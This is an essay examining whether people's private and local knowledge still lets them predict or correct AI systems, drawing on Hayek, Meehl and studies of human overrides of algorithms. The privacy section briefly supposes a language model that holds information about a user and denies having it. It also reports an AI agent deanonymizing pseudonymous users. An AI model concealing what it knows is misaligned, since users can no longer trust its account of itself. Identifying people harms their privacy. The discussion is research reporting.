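She could make her route harder for the agent to predict by tossing a coin, as Scriven recommended for people who don't know what a predictor knows. If she chose at random between two roads, the agent would be right only half the time, and with ten roads, a tenth of the time. But she couldn't predict her route either until the coin landed.

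### How long a secret plan stays useful

Most people just have plans that an AI hasn't heard about, and aren't trying to prove anyone wrong. On Friday evening, the resident in the Saturday visits example can put the chance that she will go at 60%. If she sees that the agent is still using 30%, she can predict that its estimate is 30 points too low. As in the bridge example, the error she can predict is smaller if the agent has worked out part of what she knows, for example from a birthday present she bought her sister.

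A person may not know what the agent has detected. If a birthday makes a visit much more likely than usual, the agent may have been predicting the visit for weeks before she decided on it. Her plan then gives her little or no advantage over the agent in predicting the visit, even though she has told nobody.

The plans people are most likely to carry out often leave the most evidence. Sheeran and Webb point out that many intentions fail because people don't prepare for them, as when they intend to use a condom but nobody has bought any. If the resident books a hotel and asks for a day off, she can predict more confidently that she will go, but so can an AI with access to her bookings and messages. Her advantage may shrink just as her own forecast becomes reliable. An AI that has data only on her driving has no evidence of the trip until she sets off.

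Stable intentions can predict behaviour for a long time. Conner and Norman describe a study in which people's intentions to eat healthily predicted changes in their diet six years later, especially if the intentions had stayed the same over the first six months. But an AI that could see someone's shopping would notice sooner that she was eating more vegetables. Her original intention would probably help her predict the AI's errors only until she started acting on it.

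The resident's forecast is most reliable when she has almost no time left to forget or change her mind. Suppose the agent predicts that she will take the road to the bridge as usual, but two seconds before she turns at the junction, she decides to take the road to the river. She can be almost certain that the agent is wrong, but the agent can correct its prediction as soon as she starts to turn the wheel.

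## Local knowledge and what AI can infer about it

Unlike the resident's choice at the junction, which is in her own mind, the closed bridge is a fact about her town. She knows about it only because her window faces the river. Economists have argued for eighty years about how much of this kind of local knowledge anyone could collect in one place.

### The man on the spot

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that nobody could ever give a single mind all the information it would need to run a whole economy. He was replying to some economists of the 1930s and 1940s who believed that a planning board with enough information could do it. He accepted that a committee of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules. But people also know "the particular circumstances of time and place". They know, for example, that a machine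 is standing idle, or that a warehouse has enough spare stock to cover a shortage. Another of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail empty or half full.

Hayek thought that almost everyone has some local knowledge that gives them an advantage over everyone else, much as company insiders who live near headquarters seem to trade on better information. Others can benefit from this knowledge only if they leave the decision to the person who has it or get that person's active cooperation.

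A central authority would have to work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location and quality. A merchant who knows the country's total spare cargo space still doesn't know which ship has room on Thursday. Circumstances also keep changing, and Hayek believed that economic problems arise only because they do. He concluded that planners would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

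This man still needs some news from elsewhere, and Hayek argued that prices supply it. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and people who use tin start to economize, although hardly any of them know why it has become scarce. An AI that reads the price also learns that tin is scarcer, but not which mine has closed. In Kyle's model of insider trading, the price also leaves out half of what the best-informed trader knows.

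AI weakens Hayek's point about statistics more than any other part of his argument. Planners in 1945 needed totals because no office could read every invoice in the country, but an AI can work from the invoices. That helps only with recorded facts, and *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that much of what people learn at work is never recorded. It contrasts this with chess and mathematics, which contain no hidden knowledge, so an AI can advance quickly in them without human help.

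Philosophers and economists call knowledge that people have but can't express tacit knowledge. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, described it by saying that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, a cyclist stays upright by making small corrections to the steering, but could not tell a beginner what they are.

### Why a local fact may not reach an AI

Sometimes an AI lacks a local fact only because nobody has recorded it. *AI won’t fix central planning*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for technologists, mentions a farmer who knows that one field drains badly in its southeast corner. The essay treats this as knowledge that comes from experience of a place. That is true, but the farmer can still state it in a sentence, and the AI would have it if someone typed that sentence or put a sensor in the ground.

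Other facts are recorded in places the AI can't read. Mitts and Ofir describe a Polymarket trader who appeared to know that OpenAI was about to launch a web browser. Many documents inside the company presumably mentioned the launch, but an AI that had read the entire public internet would not have seen them.

A fact can also change faster than anyone reports it. If an AI receives a shipping line's bookings once a week, its figure for the free space on a ship is out of date as soon as another customer books. Hayek's shipper gets a more current figure by telephoning the port.

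Some facts are hard to put into words. The Cosmos Institute imagines a bank manager meeting a local business owner who wants more time to repay a loan. The manager senses that something is wrong. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and small differences from their earlier meetings, but she experiences all this as a single impression and couldn't list the parts.

She can still tell the AI "I don't trust him", and an AI that knew how often she had been right before could decide how much weight to give that, as the navigation agent does with the resident's reports about the bridge. But she can't pass on her method, so the AI would have to ask her again about the next customer.

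### The argument that AI can collect local knowledge

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI is removing most of these obstacles. AI can read old paper archives and operating records that nobody had time to go through. It can learn from recordings of experts at work, including transcripts and eye-tracking data, and so pick up skills that people can't describe. It also finds patterns that no person knew, for example in card fraud. Hayek's shopkeeper might have known better than a distant executive which customer always buys peppermint ice cream, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think Walmart's central analysis of its sales data can now reverse that advantage.

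To work out what would follow, they model a company with a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. A café is worth nothing to anyone who lacks the local knowledge that goes with it. If only the manager can hold that knowledge, the company does better when she also owns the café, because she then has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. If AI makes the knowledge transferable, headquarters can own both, and this is sure to work better when

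λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. α is the share of that effort's ordinary value she could realize without headquarters. If she could realize 20% of that value alone, coordination would have to make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

Headquarters may not be able to keep track of every café. With N cafés, of which it can follow only K, the condition becomes

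λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α(N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

For ten cafés and the same α of 20%, the threshold is about 2.5 if headquarters can follow five of them and about 1.2 if it can follow all ten. An AI that doubled the information headquarters could handle would therefore halve the gain from coordination needed to justify central control.

The model shows what happens if local knowledge becomes transferable, but it can't show that AI makes it transferable. To support that claim, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite historical examples. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples, based on live forecasts of how many customers would come. Walmart began linking its stores by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock.

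These companies clearly found it worthwhile to take decisions away from local managers, but that is weaker evidence that headquarters knew what the managers knew. A shop manager may have heard that a school trip was coming on Tuesday, and the company may have accepted baking a few too many or too few cookies in order to run every shop the same way. Sales are also about the easiest local facts to collect, because the till records them.

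Central control may even reduce how much local knowledge there is to collect. In the model, a manager who doesn't own her café has less reason to study the neighbourhood's tastes. Similarly, the bridge engineer would have less reason to inspect the bridge if an AI took every finding for free.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people still have an advantage in rare situations that leave little data, in reading faces and voices, and in knowing unusual preferences. They expect this advantage to shrink to rarer and rarer cases.

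In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on their chapter, Goldfarb objects that much of a company's tacit knowledge sits at headquarters, among the people who understand marketing and supply chains. Manuals often already describe what a franchise's local owner does. AI could therefore carry knowledge from headquarters to local owners, and give one restaurant owner the kind of demand forecasts that only a large chain could once afford. If he is right, people with local facts will increasingly have their own AI to help them reason about those facts. For example, the resident who mistook an 80% reliable report for an 80% chance of a closure could have asked an AI to calculate the chance.

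### Knowledge that does not exist yet

Other economists think the idea of collecting knowledge is mistaken, because some knowledge comes into existence only when people act. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, argues that AI can gather information but can't collect what the economist Lynne Kiesling calls contextual knowledge, which includes tacit knowledge and knowledge that exists only within a particular action or exchange. The Adam Smith Institute's *Does AI make central planning work?* argues that people may not know what they would choose until they face the choice, and notes that many have gone into a shop and bought something quite different from what they went in for. Acemoglu (2023) likewise reads Hayek as saying that markets may produce new signals as well as discover existing ones.

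The Cosmos Institute's example is the Walkman, the portable cassette player that Sony launched in 1979. Sony's surveys had consistently suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that couldn't record. Akio Morita, the company's co-founder, went ahead over his colleagues' objections and was right. The essay argues that no amount of data on what consumers said they wanted would have led to the Walkman, since people wanted one partly because it existed.

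This is a good reason to expect that an AI would have struggled to forecast the Walkman's sales, but it gives people no advantage over the AI. If the demand did not exist in 1978, Morita had no private information about it. He had noticed people taking large stereos to the beach, which anyone could see. Either he drew a better conclusion from public facts than Sony's researchers did, or he made a bet that happened to succeed. The story is famous because he won, and essays about entrepreneurship less often mention executives who overruled their researchers and lost money.

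The same goes for the limits on prediction that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein draws from Hayek's work. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025), Sunstein argues that AI can't forecast events that depend on an impossibly large number of variables, such as a coin toss, and is even less likely to forecast systems whose parts influence one another. People can't forecast a coin toss either.

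People do gain private information after they act. A baker who puts a new loaf in the window on Monday knows by noon whether anyone wants it, and nobody else knows until she tells someone or the sales reach a database. Because people constantly try things, they keep gaining small, short-lived advantages, like the resident's knowledge of their Saturday plans. But the advantage belongs to whoever runs the trial, so when a company lets an AI choose the new loaf and read the till, the AI gets the result first.

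The economist Israel Kirzner made a different point, that someone can have all the facts and still not be alert to what she could do with them. In his story, a mother pays a salesman five dollars for a colourful toy to calm her teething child. It works, but then she sees that the toy is only some marbles in a clear plastic container, which she could have put together in her kitchen for less than a dollar. The Cosmos Institute concludes that alertness of this kind is hard to program. It may be, but the mother lacked it too, and an AI that knew what was in her kitchen might have suggested making the toy herself.

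### How small clues add up

A private fact stops being private in practice once an AI can infer it from other information. Suppose one in a thousand users of a website lives in a certain town, and a user complains about traffic in a way that is four times as likely from someone in that town as from anyone else. The complaint raises the probability that the user lives there from 0.1% to only 0.4%. But five independent clues of the same strength raise it to about 51%, and ten raise it to 99.9%, even if the user has never mentioned the town. Clues that are not independent, such as two complaints about the same traffic jam, raise it less.

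*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a post with several clues to its writer's location and age. The writer complains about traffic near the "Industrial Area roundabout", a crowded mall before the evening prayer and the price of tea, and remembers coming home from school in 2010 to watch the opening of the Asian Games. A reader who knows the region can tell that the writer probably lives in Doha. The writer's estimated age is 28 to 33, which fits someone who was 12 to 17 in 2010.

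Computers could do something similar before they could read well. In 2013 Michal Kosinski and two colleagues showed that Facebook likes could predict traits such as political views and sexual orientation, even when the likes had no obvious connection with them. That method needed a list of each person's likes, whereas language models can use whatever people write. *SPARC* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Staab and colleagues in which people labeled 520 real Reddit profiles with eight kinds of personal information. Language models could infer this information from the text and did not depend on having memorized it in training. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) found that even fairly simple models can infer sensitive traits from Reddit comments.

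An AI may also be able to work out who someone is. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent internet access and asked it to identify people from pseudonymous profiles and conversations. Some were users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and others had talked to Anthropic Interviewer, an AI tool that conducts interviews. The agent did work that would take a human investigator hours. Its precision was high, which means it was usually right when it named someone, but not that it could name everyone. Lermen and colleagues conclude that people who write under a pseudonym can no longer assume that identifying them would take too much effort.

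Keeping a fact private protects it less than it seems to, because models can learn which clues point to it from people who disclosed the same kind of fact. *SPARC* mentions a collection of more than 300,000 Reddit users labelled with details such as their age, job and family status, all taken from their own statements. A model can learn from such data how people of a given age write, and may then be able to infer the age of a woman who never states it.

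A user may not realize what a language model has inferred. *Hidden Signals in Language* raises the possibility that a model has information about a user and denies having it. That would make the model's errors harder for her to predict, since she has to know which facts it lacks.

Most of these results concern facts that stay the same for years and affect much of what a person writes, like a home town or an age. A fact that is one day old has had little time to show up in anyone's writing. An AI might infer from ten years of the resident's posts where she lives, that her window faces the river and that she complains when the bridge closes, but it can't infer from them whether the bridge is closed this morning unless she has already posted about it.

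### Public facts that AI gets wrong

Local facts can be public. Any American can look up a polling place or registration deadline, but the States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* points out that such details vary by state, county and even precinct, and change with every election.

Chatbots often get facts about voting wrong. Just before the November midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information and that chatbots were making these mistakes. The States United Democracy Center warns that voters can miss a deadline or send in an incomplete application if their chatbot relies on a source that is outdated or for the wrong state.

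Two studies have measured how common such errors are, but their questions differed, so their results don't show a trend. In the first, described in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, expert testers in early 2024 judged about half of the answers inaccurate. One answer, from Meta's Llama 2, was that Californians could vote by text message. The second, by Forum AI, found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026).

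People can catch these mistakes with public information. In finance terms, the chatbots fail the semi-strong test, because their answers don't reflect everything that is public. Some of the mistakes are even predictable. If a county has just moved a polling place, a chatbot that gets the address wrong will probably give the old one. A poll worker could predict that, but the voter who asks usually can't, because she doesn't know where to vote. She would have to check the official website, and in tests by the States United Democracy Center, ChatGPT and Google's AI directed people there less than half the time.

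OpenAI responded by getting better records. The newsletter Anchor Change reported that from the autumn of 2026 ChatGPT would take voting locations, deadlines and similar details from the organization Democracy Works. Better reasoning might also help a chatbot notice that its source is two years old and look for a newer one, but the chatbot would still need that newer source because it can't deduce this year's address from last year's.

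### What more sensors, better inference and secrecy can change

The farmer's field and the shipper's cargo space are problems of measurement. A soil probe would tell an AI about the wet corner, and a live link to the booking system would keep it as up to date as the shipper. But someone has to decide that the corner is worth a probe. The Cosmos Institute argues more broadly that every dataset reflects someone's earlier judgment about what mattered. A bank might keep the transcript of a meeting but not the handshake. Cheap cameras weaken this argument because they record much that nobody thought about beforehand, though people still choose where to point them. The facts that go unrecorded longest will probably be those that matter too rarely for anyone to think of measuring them.

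Even a live link has some delay. Radio signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a rover, which is a machine, has to make some decisions without waiting for instructions. When facts change too fast for a distant AI to follow, it may be another AI on site, rather than a person, that has the current information.

Better inference matters most for knowledge like the bank manager's. Polanyi may have been right that no amount of theoretical schooling could replace a driver's skill, but self-driving cars now drive well without anyone having put that skill into words. The Cosmos Institute answers that reading a road is much simpler than reading a person, and that the manager has spent years in the community and will suffer if she misjudges the loan. This could explain why she pays such close attention, but it doesn't show that a machine with a recording of her meeting with the customer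 would predict worse. A bank can test this because it eventually learns which customers repaid. Where nobody ever learns the outcome, a machine has little to learn from, but nobody can tell whether the manager's instinct is any good either. Until banks record such meetings, she also has information that the machine lacks, as a doctor does when she can see a patient and the algorithm can't.

OpenAI's launch date is different because people are deliberately keeping it from outsiders. More sensors won't reveal it unless the company allows them inside, and better inference will help only if the preparations leave public clues. Laws can support this kind of secrecy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention privacy rules and limits on how companies may use data, both of which can stop anyone from pooling records that would be technically easy to combine. But people also give such facts away for convenience,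 as when an employee reveals the launch date to an AI assistant by asking it to schedule the launch.

The resident could likewise refuse to put a camera in her window, but half the street can see the bridge. If one neighbour installs a camera and shares the pictures, the agent will detect the next closure as soon as she does.

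## Evidence on people who correct algorithms with extra information

In the bridge example, the resident corrects the agent by exactly the right number of minutes. Real people have to judge how much a private fact matters and whether it justifies overriding the algorithm, which means replacing or adjusting its recommendation. In the mid-twentieth century, psychologists began collecting evidence on how well people do this.

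### The broken leg

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a sociologist with a formula that uses facts such as a professor's age and academic subject to predict whether he will go to the cinema tonight. The formula puts the chance at 90%. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. No sensible person would still trust the formula. It leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that none appeared in the hundreds of cases used to build it.

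Meehl did not think most overrides were like this one. His book also reviewed about twenty studies comparing formulas with the judgment of clinicians and other professionals, and the formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. If the professionals had spotted the real broken legs and otherwise followed the formula, they should have beaten it. In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust wrote that clinicians who are free to override a formula seem to see too many exceptions, so their overrides introduce more errors than they correct.

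A person can do this even with a relevant fact. Suppose the formula is right 90% of the time, but only 60% of the time when the professor looks tired, which the formula doesn't take into account. An observer who overrides it in 100 such cases will correct 40 mistakes and make 60 new ones. She should become less confident that he will go, but still predict that he will. A private fact justifies reversing a yes-or-no prediction only if it makes the prediction more likely wrong than right, as a broken leg easily does. But even a weak fact can justify a small adjustment to an estimate of a quantity, such as the length of a trip.

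### How an expert can be less accurate and still know more

Comparing an expert's accuracy with an algorithm's does not show whether the expert knows anything extra. Suppose a patient's correct risk score is the sum of two parts. Blood tests contribute 0 to 40 points, spread evenly across patients, and a drug adds 5 points for the half of patients who take it. The algorithm has data on the blood tests but not on the drug. It scores the blood tests exactly right and adds 2.5 points for everyone, so it is always off by 2.5 points.

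A doctor asks each patient about the drug, but she judges the blood tests only as low or high and counts them as 10 or 30 points. Her average error is 5 points, twice the algorithm's. Yet combining the algorithm's reading of the blood tests with the patients' answers about the drug would get every patient exactly right.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, designed a test that can detect this kind of knowledge. Write X for the algorithm's inputs, Y for the outcome and Ŷ for the expert's prediction. If the expert adds nothing, then

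P(Y | X, Ŷ) = P(Y | X)

In words, once the algorithm's inputs are fixed, the expert's prediction gives no further clue to the outcome. The test checks whether this is true in four steps:

1. Find pairs of cases that are identical, or nearly so, in everything the algorithm uses.
2. Toss a coin for each pair, and on heads swap the expert's two predictions.
3. Count how many predictions are now wrong.
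4. Repeat this many times, and see how often the shuffled predictions do as well as the real ones.

Suppose a doctor sees two patients whose inputs to an algorithm are identical. She admits one, who turns out to need treatment, and sends home the other, who recovers. Swapping her decisions would turn two correct answers into two mistakes. In a single pair, this could easily be luck. But if she knew nothing beyond the algorithm's inputs, swaps across many pairs would reduce her errors about as often as they increased them. If swaps nearly always increase her errors, she must be using information the algorithm doesn't have.

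The test does not require identifying what that something is or building the best possible algorithm for comparison. It works less well when the pairs are only roughly alike, because the doctor may be responding to a difference that the algorithm could also have used.

### Patients with internal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 people who came to three American emergency departments between 2014 and 2018 with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Hospitals often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a formula from 2000 that uses nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and whether the patient has fainted. The researchers counted patients as needing hospital care if they had urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days.

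| Who goes into hospital | Share of patients admitted | Correct decisions | Share of patients needing hospital who get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Everyone scoring above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The doctors did about as well as the rule that was equally cautious. The 79% in the last row is higher than the doctors' 55%, but using that rule would have meant sending home more than a quarter of the patients who needed hospital. A hospital that looked only at these figures might conclude that it could leave the decision to the score.

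The swapping test gave a different answer. Alur and colleagues found 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. In 956 pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions would not have changed the number of errors, usually because the doctors had treated both patients the same way or both had the same outcome. In the other 44, a swap would have added errors 42 times and removed them twice. None of the 1,000 shuffled versions of the data had as few errors as the doctors' real decisions.

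The doctors may have learned, for example, that a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score leaves this out, and the patient's electronic record may too. No algorithm restricted to the same nine facts could make up for the omission.

The result shows that the doctors knew something extra, but not that they knew much, since it rests on 44 pairs out of 1,000. The test also doesn't allow for the fact that admission itself may have changed what happened to patients, because someone in a hospital bed is more likely to get urgent treatment. This risk is smaller here because a specialist, rather than the emergency doctor, usually decided on the treatment.

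Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, also found that radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays and AI models' predictions each contained information the other lacked. This was true for all five models they trained on 12,228 images, with the results of two blood tests as the right answer. The study compared the reports with the models' predictions rather than their inputs, so it can't separate an information advantage, such as knowing the patient's history, from an inference advantage, such as seeing more in the same image.

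### Screeners, judges and radiologists

People with useful information also have to know when to act on it. Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners answer calls about possible child abuse and decide which ones to investigate. Since 2016 they have used a computer-generated risk score to help them decide. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a period when a technical fault caused the computer to display some wrong scores. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault.

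*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) adds that the screeners were particularly good at avoiding errors of omission, in which a family that needs help gets none. Unlike the computer, the screeners had heard the caller. But a faulty score is easier to improve on than a sound one, and part of the screeners' success may have come from reading public or official records that the computer had misread. In later interviews, screeners said they were unsure what the score took into account.

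Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, and seemed to make more use of relevant private information and react less strongly to striking but uninformative events.

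Meehl's warning fits the 90% of judges well. The other 10% suggest that some court cases do involve real broken legs, but a court needs a record of how judges' earlier overrides turned out to tell which judges will recognize them.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of private information from the effect of an algorithm's advice. They asked radiologists to read chest X-rays with or without the patient's clinical history, and with or without predictions from an AI that had seen only the image. The histories improved the diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not help on average, even though they were accurate enough that they should have. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgment, and they treated its predictions as independent of their own, although both came from the same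 image.

### People and algorithms together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people, algorithms and people with an algorithm's help. On average, people with an AI's help did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, note that the losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision. They also cite an earlier review of 53 articles, in which people with an algorithm's help did best in only 16.

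These averages are weaker evidence about private information than they seem. Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, point out that some of the experiments gave people no information that the model lacked, and that others gave expert tasks to untrained members of the public. We shouldn't expect people in either situation to improve on the model.

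Guo and colleagues reanalysed the judgments of 5,524 people who had tried to tell real videos from AI-generated ones. They calculated how much an ideal decision-maker could have learned from each set of predictions or judgments, as a share of what all the available information would have allowed. The share was about 65% for the AI's predictions, about 15% for people's unaided judgments, and about 30% for the judgments people made after seeing the AI's predictions. People therefore discarded more than half of the useful information the AI had given them.

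Most of this evidence concerns old systems. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, and the algorithms in the hotline and emergency-room studies are older. Newer studies suggest that some of the losses are avoidable. In McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring experiment, each person made 25 imaginary decisions with advice from one of several algorithms. The most helpful algorithm was designed for people who follow advice only when they are unsure. People who had its advice did better than people who had none and better than the best algorithm alone.

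### Counting the same evidence twice

The radiologists' mistake of treating the AI's opinion as independent is called correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how large its effects can be. Suppose a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If only one of them examines a patient and raises the alarm, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease, because most alarms are false. If both raise it and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%.

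But suppose the AI responds to the same shadow on the same X-ray and always raises the alarm when the doctor does. Its alarm then adds no information, so the chance is still 6.5%, and a doctor who thinks it is 83% has counted the same evidence twice.

Amin and colleagues build a model in which a person and an AI each average equally reliable clues about some quantity. The person knows how reliable each average is but ignores that the two averages share some clues. The table below applies their formulas to a doctor who has six clues and already knows two-thirds of the AI's clues, however many it has. What everyone knew beforehand is worth another six clues. The figures are average squared errors, scaled so that someone with no clues scores 1.

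| AI's clues | Clues shared with the doctor | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor who double-counts | Best use of both averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The weakest AI makes the doctor's estimate slightly worse, even though it has a clue that she lacks. The AI with six clues helps her, and their combined estimate is better than either one's alone. The AI with nine clues has all of hers and three more, so mixing her estimate into its own can only make it worse.

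Even a weak AI improves a person's estimates if she already knows fewer than half of its clues. If she knows more than half, a weak AI makes her estimates worse, so she should listen only to a more capable one.

If the person keeps double-counting as the AI gains clues, the AI alone eventually does better than the two together, and this can happen while she still has clues that the AI lacks. An ideal reasoner would never make the AI's estimate worse, and would improve it if those extra clues added anything. The model therefore separates the value of her private information from her ability to use it. However, it includes only one kind of mistake, and researchers haven't yet measured how much the clues overlap in real work.

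Holstein and colleagues tested whether people make better estimates when told what an AI can't see. In their study, 664 people estimated house prices with a model's help. Everyone saw some facts about each house that were hidden from the model, and some participants got reminders of this, either during practice or next to each house. The reminders made people more likely to blend the model's estimate with their own judgment, but their estimates were no more accurate. Inexperienced participants who were reminded only during practice did worse.

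In every group of that experiment, however, people using the model did better than the model alone. They evidently gained something from the extra facts, but general advice to think about those facts didn't help them gain more.

More specific help seems to work better. Guo and colleagues also ran an experiment on house prices, with 421 people and two equally accurate models. One model used two facts that participants couldn't interpret, while the other used only facts they understood. When the screen highlighted where the first model offered information that people tended to miss, its advice cut their average error by 6.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for an ordinary explanation. The second model offered less new information, and with the same highlighting, average error fell by only 5.3 points.

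### Errors in the same direction

A second forecaster can also add little to the first because both make the same mistakes. Suppose each forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors are uncorrelated, averaging the two forecasts reduces the standard deviation to about 7 points. If the correlation is −0.5, so that one forecaster tends to be too high when the other is too low, it falls to 5. With a correlation of 0.96, it is 9.9, almost the same as for one forecaster alone.

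Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person can be sure of gaining from an AI without knowing how accurate it is. People are often in this position, since companies keep changing their models and many questions are new. The person in their analysis can compare the AI's forecasts with her own, but rarely finds out the right answer. When the AI's forecast is higher or lower than she would have predicted from her own, she should move her estimate a little in that direction.

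Byun and Wilder prove that this is certain to help on average if the AI's forecasts have a known minimum connection with the truth and its errors are unrelated to hers or tend to go the other way. When the errors tend to go the same way, she can be sure of a gain only if the AI is accurate enough, or her own forecasts poor enough, to outweigh the shared mistakes. If she knew exactly how her errors and the AI's were related, she could benefit from almost any new information.

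They then compared people's errors with those of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The errors had a correlation of 0.963 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and 0.216 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. Asking the model to argue against the obvious view lowered the correlation to 0.498 on ForecastBench and −0.338 on the experiments. The latter was the only negative correlation that any of their prompts produced, and in that case combining the model's predictions with people's reduced the squared error by about 6%.

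The correlation of 0.963 probably exaggerates how alike people and GPT-5 are. If two forecasters both give an event a 10% chance and it happens, both are off by 90 points in the same direction, even if 10% was a reasonable estimate. Much of the correlation may reflect surprises that nobody could have foreseen. Even so, the correlation gives little reason to think that people had many insights into these questions that the model lacked.

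Such questions mostly depend on public information, so they are a fair test of whether people have an inference advantage. Superforecasters, people who have repeatedly done best in forecasting competitions, are the hardest for an AI to beat. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported an error score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model it tested, where lower is better. The institute expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

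That is only a projection, with an uncertainty range of about two years. But the leading models of late 2026 are much more capable than the ones the institute tested, so it would be unwise to count on even the best human forecasters to find errors in their forecasts by thinking harder about the same news. Someone who has heard what a government will announce tomorrow is in a much better position to find such errors, even if they are bad at forecasting.

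### Misreading a private fact

Even tomorrow's news is hard to trade on. In November 2023 the investment firm Elm Wealth gave 118 young adults with training in finance $50 each and let them bet on American shares and government bonds after reading the next day's front page of the *Wall Street Journal*. Most were graduate students at selective universities. The pages came from 15 days between 2008 and 2022, and the firm had blacked out anything that revealed what prices had done.

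In Elm Wealth's *When a Crystal Ball Isn’t Enough to Make You Rich* (2024), participants guessed the direction of the market correctly on 51.5% of about 2,000 trades. Tossing a coin would do that well fairly often. They did better with bonds, at 56%, than with shares, at 48%, but bet more on shares. Nearly half lost money and about one in six lost everything, often because they had borrowed many times their stake. They did not bet more on the days when they were more likely to be right.

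The participants were in the same position as the resident watching the road crew unload signs beside the bridge. They had the kind of information that should make a price's errors predictable, but most could not work out which way the errors went. Jobs news moves the market only if the number differs from what investors expected, and a good number can lower share prices if it makes an interest rate rise more likely.

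The front pages did contain useful information. Elm Wealth devised a simple rule based on whether the news pointed to a stronger economy, higher inflation and so on, and it would have been right 58% of the time for shares and 64% for bonds. The firm could check the rule against the same 15 days, so these figures may overstate its accuracy. Five experienced traders also played and guessed right about 63% of the time. They skipped about a third of the chances to bet, bet heavily on others, and more than doubled their money on average.

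Elm Wealth chose those five traders for their success, and they made only about 100 trades between them, so their exact score means little. But they were selective in a way Meehl thought most clinicians were not. They treated most of the next day's news as too weak a reason to act, unlike the broken leg in Meehl's example.

More facts can make a person's judgment worse. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) simulated a reader who learns some facts about a house and infers the rest. Using records of about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis, they showed that the reader did better with ten facts chosen for each house than with all 43. The reader was slightly wrong about how the facts were related, so some true facts led to false conclusions. Real people may respond differently, but Elm Wealth's players also drew wrong conclusions from many of the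 true facts they had.

### Overriding a superhuman agent

The emergency-room result would hold even if the algorithm were much more intelligent, as long as it still had only the same nine facts. But a superhuman agent probably wouldn't stop at nine facts. It could read the patient's whole record, notice that the list of medicines was missing, and ask for it. Much of what the emergency doctors knew may have been no harder to get than that list. The agent would have more trouble getting what doctors notice but can't put into words, and the swapping test can't measure how much of the doctors' advantage came from such knowledge.

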